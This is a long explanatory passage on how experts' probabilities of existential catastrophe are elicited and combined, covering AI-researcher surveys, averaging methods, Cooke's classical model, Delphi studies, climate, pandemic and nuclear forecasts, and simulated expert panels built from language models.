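Scribner's wording is the closest to what Amodei said. A war that killed a billion people could count as a catastrophe for civilisation without ending the species. If a fifth of the very bad outcomes ended in extinction, a 25% chance of a very bad outcome would mean a 5% chance of extinction. Amodei's two figures from 2025 also add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a mediocre future. He seems to have been dividing the future roughly into good and bad rather than estimating the chance of a precisely defined event.

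The condition about regulation also changes the number. Suppose a person expects a 25% chance of catastrophe without proper regulation and 5% with it, and thinks the two cases are equally likely. Their overall estimate is 15%. Quoting the 25% without its condition would overstate that estimate, and adding the condition to an overall estimate, as the summary seems to do, would also misstate the person's view.

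Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, avoided some of this confusion in *My views on "doom"* (2023) by answering several questions separately. He estimated about a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI arriving, and a nearly 50% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in that time. Either number could appear beside his name in a list of p(doom) figures.

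### Databases of estimates

In April 2020 Aird published a spreadsheet of every estimate he could find of existential catastrophe or a similarly extreme outcome, such as a large loss in the expected value of humanity's future. He included informal sources, such as articles on a careers advice website, and invited readers to send more. He also offered a blank copy so people could record their own numbers before seeing anyone else's. He partly wanted to stop readers from relying too heavily on a single source, as he expected many to do with Ord.

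Many of Aird's entries come from the appendix to Beard and colleagues' review, which they compiled at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The appendix describes how people produced each of its 67 claims in more detail than his spreadsheet does, but it leaves out Ord's table and many of the informal sources. CSER researchers also built TERRA, a bibliography of publications on existential risk that they compile with the help of volunteers and machine learning.

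Averaging the entries in such a list produces a number with no clear meaning. The four early figures from Leslie, Rees, Bostrom and Stern, over their original periods, are 30%, 50%, 25% and 9.5%. Their average is 29%, but the events range from the end of present civilisation to extinction, and the periods range from one century to no limit. Only Leslie's and Stern's figures can be converted to the same quantity, the chance of extinction within a century, which is 6.9% for Leslie and 9.5% for Stern. Stern's figure is an assumption for weighing costs and benefits, so even these two are not independent forecasts.

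Even with a common definition, individual estimates would be hard to combine. Hinton moved his estimate towards other people's, so an average that includes both him and them counts their opinions more than once. Carlsmith's 5% from 2021 and his later figure of more than 10% would count as two entries from one person. Other statements don't give an exact value. Hubinger gave only a lower limit, and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune, "It's not zero". According to Scribner, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers catastrophe from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", but readers can turn that into a number only if they know his estimate for nuclear war.

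Some comparisons are still possible. Extinction within the next ten years would also be an existential catastrophe within the next hundred, so Hubinger's statement implies a more than 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2120. Ord's estimate for unaligned AI is lower, at 1 in 10. Amodei's 25% is only an upper limit on his probability of extinction, which could be 20% or 1%.

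## Surveys of experts and how answers are combined

In a survey, everyone answers the same question at about the same time, which avoids the main problem with lists of published estimates. Beard and colleagues give two reasons why pooling the answers might help. First, if people judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, their errors tend to cancel out as the group grows. Second, their biases may cancel out. Neither argument works well when people share a bias or influence one another, which is likely in a small field whose members attend the same conferences.

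### The 2008 conference survey

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses at the chance of several kinds of disaster before 2100. The median answer for human extinction from any cause was 19%.

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
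| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's comparison figure of 2% for engineered pandemics comes from this table. For AI, the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are both 5%, which suggests that respondents expected an AI disaster that killed a billion people to kill everyone. For a natural pandemic, the median for extinction is a hundredth of the median for a billion deaths.

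Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They don't state how many people replied. They also left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and four others leave the question blank because they think the event is impossible. The median of the five answers is 5%, but counting the blanks as zeros lowers it to 1%.

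### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run a much larger survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. All had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, paid respondents and described the topic only as the future of AI progress.

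All respondents answered a question about the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task. Nearly all also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

| Event | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
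| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

The extinction questions behind the 5% median also cover permanent disempowerment. Headlines presented the figure as researchers' estimate of the chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts says that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents gave to each outcome, and some respondents wrote in the comments that they had other outcomes in mind. Answers also varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90% of answers to the most general question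 ran from 0% to 70%.

The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was 10%, twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. The medians differ this much partly because people favour round numbers. 47% of the group asked about AI advances in general answered 10% or more, compared with 51% of the group asked about losing control, and this small difference moved the median from 5% to 10%. But the means also differ by 3.2 percentage points, and with groups this large, chance alone would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. Naming a specific cause probably made extinction seem more likely.

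Adding a 100-year limit left the median at 5%, so respondents either expect nearly all the risk to fall within a century or paid little attention to the period. The question about long-run effects produced the lowest mean, although it would be expected to produce the highest because it assumes that the machines exist and includes other terrible outcomes. Its format may have lowered the answers, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

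The medians have hardly changed. In 2022 they were also 5% for AI advances and 10% for loss of control, and the median for an extremely bad long-run effect has been 5% since 2016. In October 2025 AI Impacts described the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon", and a study from November 2026 still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. A 2019 survey of similar researchers by Zhang and colleagues found a lower median of 2% for an extremely bad effect, according to the 2025 journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

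Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked 89 people at a Harvard talk a modified version of the general question. Their version asked people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", and it offered seven ranges instead of an empty box. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. Five of the seven ranges were above 20%, which may have made high answers seem normal. But these people had also chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so comparing their answers with answers to the original question cannot show how much the wording mattered.

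Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI will overtake people, which feed into some risk estimates, including Ord's. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to framing, but it describes the earlier milestone as doing most professions as well as a typical person, a much easier milestone than the survey's. Grace and colleagues are less sure of the cause. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations came after questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon.

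Respondents also gave later dates when asked how likely a development was by a given year than when asked in what year it would reach a given probability. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. Grace and colleagues conclude that even the combined answer to any one question may be an inaccurate guide.

### Very small probabilities

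Few people have practice distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance. If a survey asks for a percentage, respondents are likely to give 0% or 1% for both.

Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 tournament, tested how the format of a question affects the answers of college-educated members of the public. When they asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

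AI Impacts doubts that the same problem affects its own survey much. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave answers well above 5%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny chance. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents, though one might expect them to have lowered their estimates after coming across other unlikely events.

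These arguments are good for people who have a definite number in mind, but weaker for people who say 5% to express a feeling that something is unlikely. However, Karger's test does not show that the lower answers are better. It changed the format and added examples at the same time, so either could have caused the drop, and an example of 1 in 300,000 may pull answers towards itself. The safest conclusion is that many members of the public have no stable probability of extinction for a survey to measure.

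Splitting a hazard into alternative causes usually raises estimates of its probability, while splitting it into successive stages tends to lower them. In a 1994 experiment by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, students put the share of American deaths from natural causes at 58%. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Psychologists call this unpacking. Sandberg and Bostrom list it among the biases that probably affected their survey, whose respondents considered eight hazards as well as the total.

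### Four ways to average

Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 13.2% and their median is 5%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five answers and takes the fifth root, is much lower:

(0.001 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5)^(1/5) ≈ 3.0%

A fourth method converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts the result back into a probability. This gives 3.5%. The table shows how the four results change if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

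| Method | Original answers | Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | Highest answer rises from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 23.0% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 3.0% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 8.2% |

The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks that one of the five experts is correct and has no idea which. It depends mostly on the highest answers. In this example, the expert who said 50% contributes 10 of the 13.2 percentage points, so one careless or exaggerated answer can greatly raise the average. High answers had the same effect in the 2023 survey, where the mean answer to the general question was more than three times the median.

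A median protects against this but ignores most of the information in the answers. A median of 5% stays at 5% whether the most worried expert says 50% or 99%. If 51 people say 0.1% and 49 say 50%, the median is 0.1%, which would be a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on prevention. Beard and colleagues cite a related objection from Alexey Turchin, who thinks safety planners should prepare for the earliest date at which human-level AI could arrive instead of the median date.

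The geometric mean of probabilities treats the difference between 0.1% and 1% as equal to the difference between 1% and 10%. This suits estimates that differ by orders of magnitude, but it has a logical flaw, because the combined chances of catastrophe and of avoiding it need not add up to 100%. For the same experts, the geometric means are 3.0% for catastrophe and 84.2% for avoiding it, a total of only 87.2%.

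Using odds removes the flaw, because the odds against an event are 1 divided by the odds for it. Unlike the mean, the method also handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery leads all five experts to double their odds, the combined odds double as well, so it makes no difference whether the experts update before or after their answers are combined.

Both geometric methods give a result of zero if anyone answers 0%, however many others give higher answers. An analyst has to drop the zeros or replace them with a small number, and the choice matters. In the table, replacing a zero with 0.1% gives about four times the result of replacing it with 0.0001%. AI Impacts accepts that many of its 0% and 1% answers might stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This does not affect its medians and barely affects its means, but it would greatly affect a geometric mean.

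All four methods can be too cautious when people have different evidence. Suppose two analysts start at 1%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 5%. Any average of the two estimates is 5%. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by about 5.2, so if the two pieces are independent, someone who had both would reach 21.5%. If both analysts had found the same evidence, 5% would be right. When a survey collects only numbers, researchers cannot tell whether the evidence was shared or separate. Weighting all answers equally also assumes that everyone's judgement is equally good, which is why some researchers prefer to weight experts by their performance.

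### Why medians do not combine

Multiplying medians is as unreliable as dividing the 2022 tournament's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe. Beard and colleagues give the example of multiplying a group's median probability that superintelligent AI will arrive by its median probability that the AI will then cause extinction. A hypothetical group of three experts illustrates how far the product can be from the group's median for extinction.

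| Expert | AI arrives | Extinction if it arrives | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| **Median** | **50%** | **50%** | **9%** |

Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, almost three times the median of the experts' own results in the last column. Multiplying the two means gives 23.5%, about twice the mean of those results (11.6%), because the experts who think AI is most likely to arrive fear it least.

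Median estimates for separate hazards cannot be added to get the median estimate of total risk. Suppose three people each expect a 10% chance of extinction, one from AI, one from nuclear war and one from an engineered pandemic, and each gives the other two hazards no chance. The median for every hazard is 0%, yet all three people put the total at 10%. The means can be added in this case, since each hazard has a mean of about 3.3% and the three sum to 10%.

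The medians in the 2008 survey don't show how much extinction risk respondents assigned to hazards missing from the list, such as climate change or a totalitarian world government. The medians for the listed hazards add up to 16.6%, leaving out nuclear war, which the row for all wars already includes. This is 2.4 percentage points below the median total of 19%, and a reader might mistake the difference for the risk respondents assigned to unlisted hazards. To find that figure, one would have to subtract each person's hazard estimates from the same person's total, allowing for any overlap between hazards, and then take the median.

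## Structured expert elicitation

In structured elicitation, researchers either test the experts and give more weight to those who do well, or have the experts compare reasons and revise their answers. Cooke's classical model is the best-known method of the first kind, and Delphi and IDEA are methods of the second. In a survey, researchers do neither, and they usually count all answers equally.

### Cooke's classical model

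The risk analyst Roger Cooke and his colleagues have used his "classical model" since the 1980s. Experts answer a set of calibration questions, whose answers only the researchers know, along with the questions the study is about. For each quantity they give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall in those intervals about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

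Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, sets out the two scores that determine an expert's weight. With three percentiles, the calibration score is:

*C* = P(χ² ≥ 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ))

Here *N* is the number of calibration questions, *p*ᵢ is the probability the expert gave to interval *i*, *s*ᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in that interval, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. *C* is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, so scores closer to 1 are better.

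The information score rewards narrow ranges. If *r*ᵢ is the share of all plausible values that interval *i* covers, the score for one question is:

*I* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

The expert's overall score is the average over the questions. The expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I* if *C* is above a cut-off, and zero otherwise.

Suppose three experts answer 20 questions whose answers could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 100. For every question, Expert A gives 40, 50 and 60 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. B's range is half as wide as A's, and C's is half as wide as B's. If an expert were perfectly calibrated, 1 true answer would fall below the 5th percentile, 9 between the 5th and 50th, 9 between the 50th and 95th, and 1 above the 95th.

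| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 8, 2 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 85% |
| B | 3, 8, 6, 3 | 0.09 | 1.76 | 0.16 | 15% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.38 | 0.0003 | 0% |

Expert C gives the most precise answers, but half of the true values lie outside C's 90% ranges. C's calibration score is therefore below the cut-off of 0.01, and C gets no weight. Narrowing the ranges raises an expert's information score slowly but can lower the calibration score by a factor of hundreds, so experts cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

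Cooke's calibration score compares an expert's whole set of answers with the whole set of outcomes. Cooke does not weight experts by their Brier scores, because scoring each answer separately can miss an obvious failure. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same Brier score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. The cut-off is there to encourage honesty, since experts can then maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The theory does not say where the cut-off should be.

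Weighting experts by performance makes sense only if a good score reflects lasting skill. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) argues that anyone who ignores performance when combining answers is assuming that differences between experts come from luck. Researchers can test this assumption by setting the weights with some of the calibration questions and scoring the combined forecast on the rest. In such tests, performance weighting has generally beaten equal weighting. These results support the method for questions similar to the calibration questions, but the questions a study is about may be much harder. Most studies also use only about ten calibration questions, which is enough to detect only large differences between experts.

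### Ice sheets and sea level

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues used Cooke's model in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). They held two-day workshops in the United States and Britain with 22 ice-sheet experts, who answered 16 calibration questions. A typical question about the future, reproduced in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, was how many millimetres run-off from Greenland would add to sea level if the world warmed by 5°C by 2100.

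Bamber and colleagues left out two experts who had misunderstood part of the task. The calibration scores of the other 20 ranged from about 0.00000001 to 0.52, while their information scores differed by less than a factor of three. Only eight had calibration scores above the cut-off of 0.01, and the top two together received 58% of the weight. A higher cut-off would have improved the combined score slightly but left only those two experts, so the researchers chose the lower one to include a wider range of views.

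With 2°C of warming, the median estimate was that ice sheets would add 26 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. With 5°C, the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm. When other causes were included, such as the expansion of warmer water, the 95th percentile for the total rise was above two metres. For 2300, Resources' *Iceman Cometh* gives a 90% range for the ice sheets at 5°C from a fall of 9 cm to a rise of 9.7 metres.

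The experts also estimated how likely the ice sheets were to lose unusual amounts of ice together. For 2300, the separate 95th percentiles for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica add up to about 12.1 metres of sea-level rise, but adding them assumes that all three extremes always coincide. If the ice sheets were independent, the 95th percentile for the total would be 8.2 metres. The experts' answers implied 9.7 metres. An ordinary survey that collected only separate estimates could not have distinguished between these cases.

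The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has since published lower central projections. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* reports the IPCC's projections of total sea-level rise by 2100 as 44 cm with low emissions and 68 cm with fairly high emissions. These include only processes that scientists can model with medium confidence. The IPCC also gives a low-likelihood projection for very high emissions that includes less certain processes, with an 83rd percentile of 161 cm. The scenarios differ from those in the elicitation, but much of the disagreement about extreme sea levels concerns processes that models cannot yet represent well.

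### Delphi and IDEA

The American research organisation RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts first read the same briefing and give their estimates separately, with reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and anyone whose estimate is far from the rest has to justify it. The experts revise their estimates, and the facilitator repeats the process until the estimates settle or the planned rounds are over. Because the summary is anonymous, a famous professor's argument should carry no more weight than anyone else's.

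*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study usually takes three or four months and that specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A US assessment of five nuclear power plants, published in 1990, needed several hundred experts and took years.

Agreement at the end of a Delphi study can be misleading. If five experts start at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40% and finish at 3%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 10%, the median is still 5%, but the group looks much more certain. Some may have learned from a good argument, while others may have moved towards the middle to avoid standing out.

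In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts first look into the question on their own, then discuss their disagreements directly. Each then gives a private, anonymous estimate, and the researchers combine the estimates mathematically. The experts don't have to reach a consensus, so their final estimates can show how much disagreement remains. However, Beard and colleagues warn that direct discussion can push people towards the most extreme views in the group, especially when they identify with opposing camps.

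### No calibration questions about extinction

Cooke's method needs questions with known answers, and there are none about human extinction. Researchers could test AI experts on short-term progress in AI, or nuclear experts on recent crises, but Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to tell how skill at such questions relates to skill at long-range ones. The link is closer when experts tested on run-off from Greenland go on to estimate its future run-off.

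Experts' forecasts are harder to check when the probabilities are very small. Suppose an expert gives a 0.1% chance to each of many independent events. By the rule of three, researchers could rule out a true rate of 1% at the 5% significance level only if about 300 of these events could have happened and none did. No expert has made 300 forecasts of independent events that resemble extinction.

Some researchers have looked for other ways to weight experts. Experts can rate each other, but this may measure reputation more than accuracy. Researchers can also repeat a question later and give more weight to experts whose answers stay the same. In an earlier study of ice sheets, Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts for the same estimates two years apart. A changed answer might mean that the expert had been guessing or had learned something, and researchers would want to penalise only the guessing.

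Delphi and IDEA do not need calibration questions. They may improve estimates of the probability of extinction by exposing misunderstandings and bad arguments, but they cannot remove an error that the whole panel shares.

### Climate tipping points

For *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler, Hall and colleagues questioned 52 scientists in 2005 and 2006. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small further change in, for example, temperature has a disproportionate effect. The study covered the Atlantic ocean circulation, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the El Niño pattern in the Pacific. Nine of the scientists declined to give any probabilities.

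The other 43 experts gave a lower and an upper probability for each event they felt able to judge. In betting terms, an expert who answers 10% to 60% would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, and would sell such a ticket for 60 cents or more. To reduce overconfidence, a computer questionnaire first asked which outcome was more likely and which verbal descriptions of its probability the expert could rule out. It then asked for the bounds and checked them for contradictions. The experts could revise their answers after seeing the compiled results.

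Kriegler and colleagues had no track records on which to base the experts' weights, so they tried several sets of weights. If four experts give lower bounds of 0%, 10%, 30% and 60% for a probability, equal weights produce an average of 25%. If each weight can be anything from zero to twice its equal share, the lowest possible average is 5%, with the weight split equally between the first two experts. The table shows the lower bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five tipping points under both approaches.

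| Warming above the level in 2000 | Equal weights | Weights that give the lowest result |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2°C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4°C | 36% | 16% |
| More than 4°C | 69% | 56% |

The best-known results are the lower bounds of 16% and 56% in the last column. The corresponding upper bounds were 100%, so the results are much more informative about how low the probability could be than about how high. Experts who worry about tipping points may have been more willing to take part. Asking about an event can also make it seem more likely, although many respondents resisted this. For warming below 2°C, respondents gave a lower bound of zero in 71% of cases.

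These figures are probabilities of triggering a change, which may then take centuries to finish. One expert declined to give a probability for Greenland because even the fastest melting would take 600 years, which the expert considered too slow to be dangerous. To estimate existential risk from these figures, an analyst would still need an escalation factor.

Later assessments have generally put the thresholds lower. *Tipping points ahead* reports that scientists once placed them at more than 5°C above pre-industrial levels, and that recent reports suggest some could be at 1–2°C. *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* adds that successive IPCC reports have raised the likelihood of tipping points. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* puts the chance of passing Greenland's threshold this century at 24.8%, even if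 governments aim to limit warming to 1.5°C, but says the result depends heavily on its assumptions.

Researchers can also simulate the tipping points. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* estimates the probability of tipping as the share of simulations in which at least one of four systems tips. Each temperature path was simulated with 11,000 combinations of thresholds, timescales and interactions. This method handles the links between systems consistently, but someone still has to choose the input ranges.

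### Pandemics and nuclear war

Some experts reject the question before giving a number. David Manheim, a catastrophic-risk researcher, interviewed infectious-disease experts about the possibility of a natural disease killing a billion people. According to Beard and colleagues, the experts had little experience with probabilities and tended to deny that such a disease was possible. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could have catastrophic effects and asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not. He then had the experts imagine what properties such a disease would need.

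After this, their views were reasonably close. Only one still called the event impossible, now arguing that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. The interviews were unpublished when Beard and colleagues described them, and the experts would not let the interviewer quote them because they feared for their reputations. His questions exposed a weak argument, but persuading people that an event is possible before asking for its probability may also raise their estimates.

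In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported conditional forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people.

| Condition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
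| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

A single forecaster who gave the first two figures, 0.3% and 1.5%, would be implying at most a 20% chance that AI would reach the virologists' level in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. If the conditional forecast is still accepted, it therefore implies a risk closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. But the experts had misjudged how fast AI was improving, which is a reason to be cautious about their estimates of its effect on the risk.

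The institute had earlier asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. Spread evenly over about twenty years, these are annual risks of roughly 0.25% and 0.05%, well below Hellman's estimate of around 1% a year for a major nuclear war. Ten million deaths is far below the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, a tenth of humanity, so these forecasts imply a still lower probability of a nuclear war that severe.

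### The 272-expert study of AI

Beard and colleagues had recommended a more structured approach to estimating AI risk, where most estimates came from simple surveys. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks over the next five years. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. About four in five experts completed every round.

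For every risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first for a future with no new safeguards against AI risks, then for one in which governments and companies adopt cost-effective measures.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
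| People using AI for cyberattacks or weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. But the definition of catastrophe was broad, including, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial losses, or the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and a million deaths is roughly a thousandth of the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting projects with much higher death thresholds estimated the risk by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%.

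MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, says that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks. That is a reason for governments to act on the results, but the 10% is not an estimate of existential risk. To derive one, we would need to know how much of the 10% is the probability of a large financial loss and how much is the probability of something far worse.

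The 24 probabilities also cannot be added up. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one occurring would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same event. The categories overlap, since AI that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under either of the first two rows. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was, particularly for risks with no historical base rate.

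### Language models in place of experts

Lorenz and Fritz propose replacing the human panel with language models to save time and money. Their program gives several copies of a model different professional roles, such as a malware specialist or a glacier researcher. Each copy receives the same evidence and writes an estimate with reasons. Another copy summarises the answers without saying which copy gave which, and the role-playing copies then revise their estimates, as panellists do in an ordinary Delphi study.

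The first test used quantities with known values. Lorenz and Fritz took three sets of published results showing how often AI systems succeed at cybersecurity tasks, removed one result at a time and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the rest. For this test the panel answered once, without revising. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for always guessing the mean of the other results. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the tasks, the estimates became much worse. This suggests that the models were using relevant knowledge about the systems, and that the method depends on having it.

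Lorenz and Fritz then compared the models with human panels. In one earlier study, two groups of cybersecurity experts had estimated how likely someone was to succeed in developing malware with help from AI, and their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 differed from the first group by only 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8. In another study, the models gave unexpectedly low estimates of the money lost in a ransomware attack. Their written reasoning showed that they had multiplied the average ransom by the chance that a victim pays, although the question concerned only victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, most of the gap disappeared.

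For sea level, the models answered the same questions that Bamber and colleagues had asked human experts. In the warmer scenario for 2050, both models' medians were about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. The two models' estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. Adding observations from after 2018 to the briefing lowered GPT-5.1's medians by 11% to 28%. Updating the human experts' estimates in this way would have required a new set of workshops. The original study was public before either model's training ended, so its results may have been in their training data.

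A panel of simulated experts is also less diverse than it looks. On the ransomware questions, changing the role moved the first estimates by 2.4 percentage points on average, while changing the underlying model moved them by 4.8. After the panel exchanged reasons, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but that between models was still 4.4. Five copies of one model therefore provide much less independent judgement than five people, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In the tests with known answers, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

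Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the method to estimate specific quantities in a risk model from evidence the analyst supplies. The models' estimates differed most from people's, and from each other, for distant dates and open-ended numbers, such as the number of attackers. A forecast of extinction by 2100 is also far from any known case, and there is no withheld result to check it against.

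## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters, set up the tournament. They paid experts and superforecasters to try to change each other's minds. It ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Bridget Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but another of the institute's posts counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

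The superforecasters had proved their skill on questions about elections, prices and protests, which usually resolved within a year or two. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or climate change in universities, companies and think tanks. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who counted as an expert and in which field. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said this was a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on such a project.

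Participants debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Everyone estimated the chance of extinction and of global catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also answered some of 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, and the definition of a catastrophe caused by AI was three pages long.

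### Stages and rewards

In the first stage, participants made their forecasts alone. In the second, they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, and wrote more than five million words in total.

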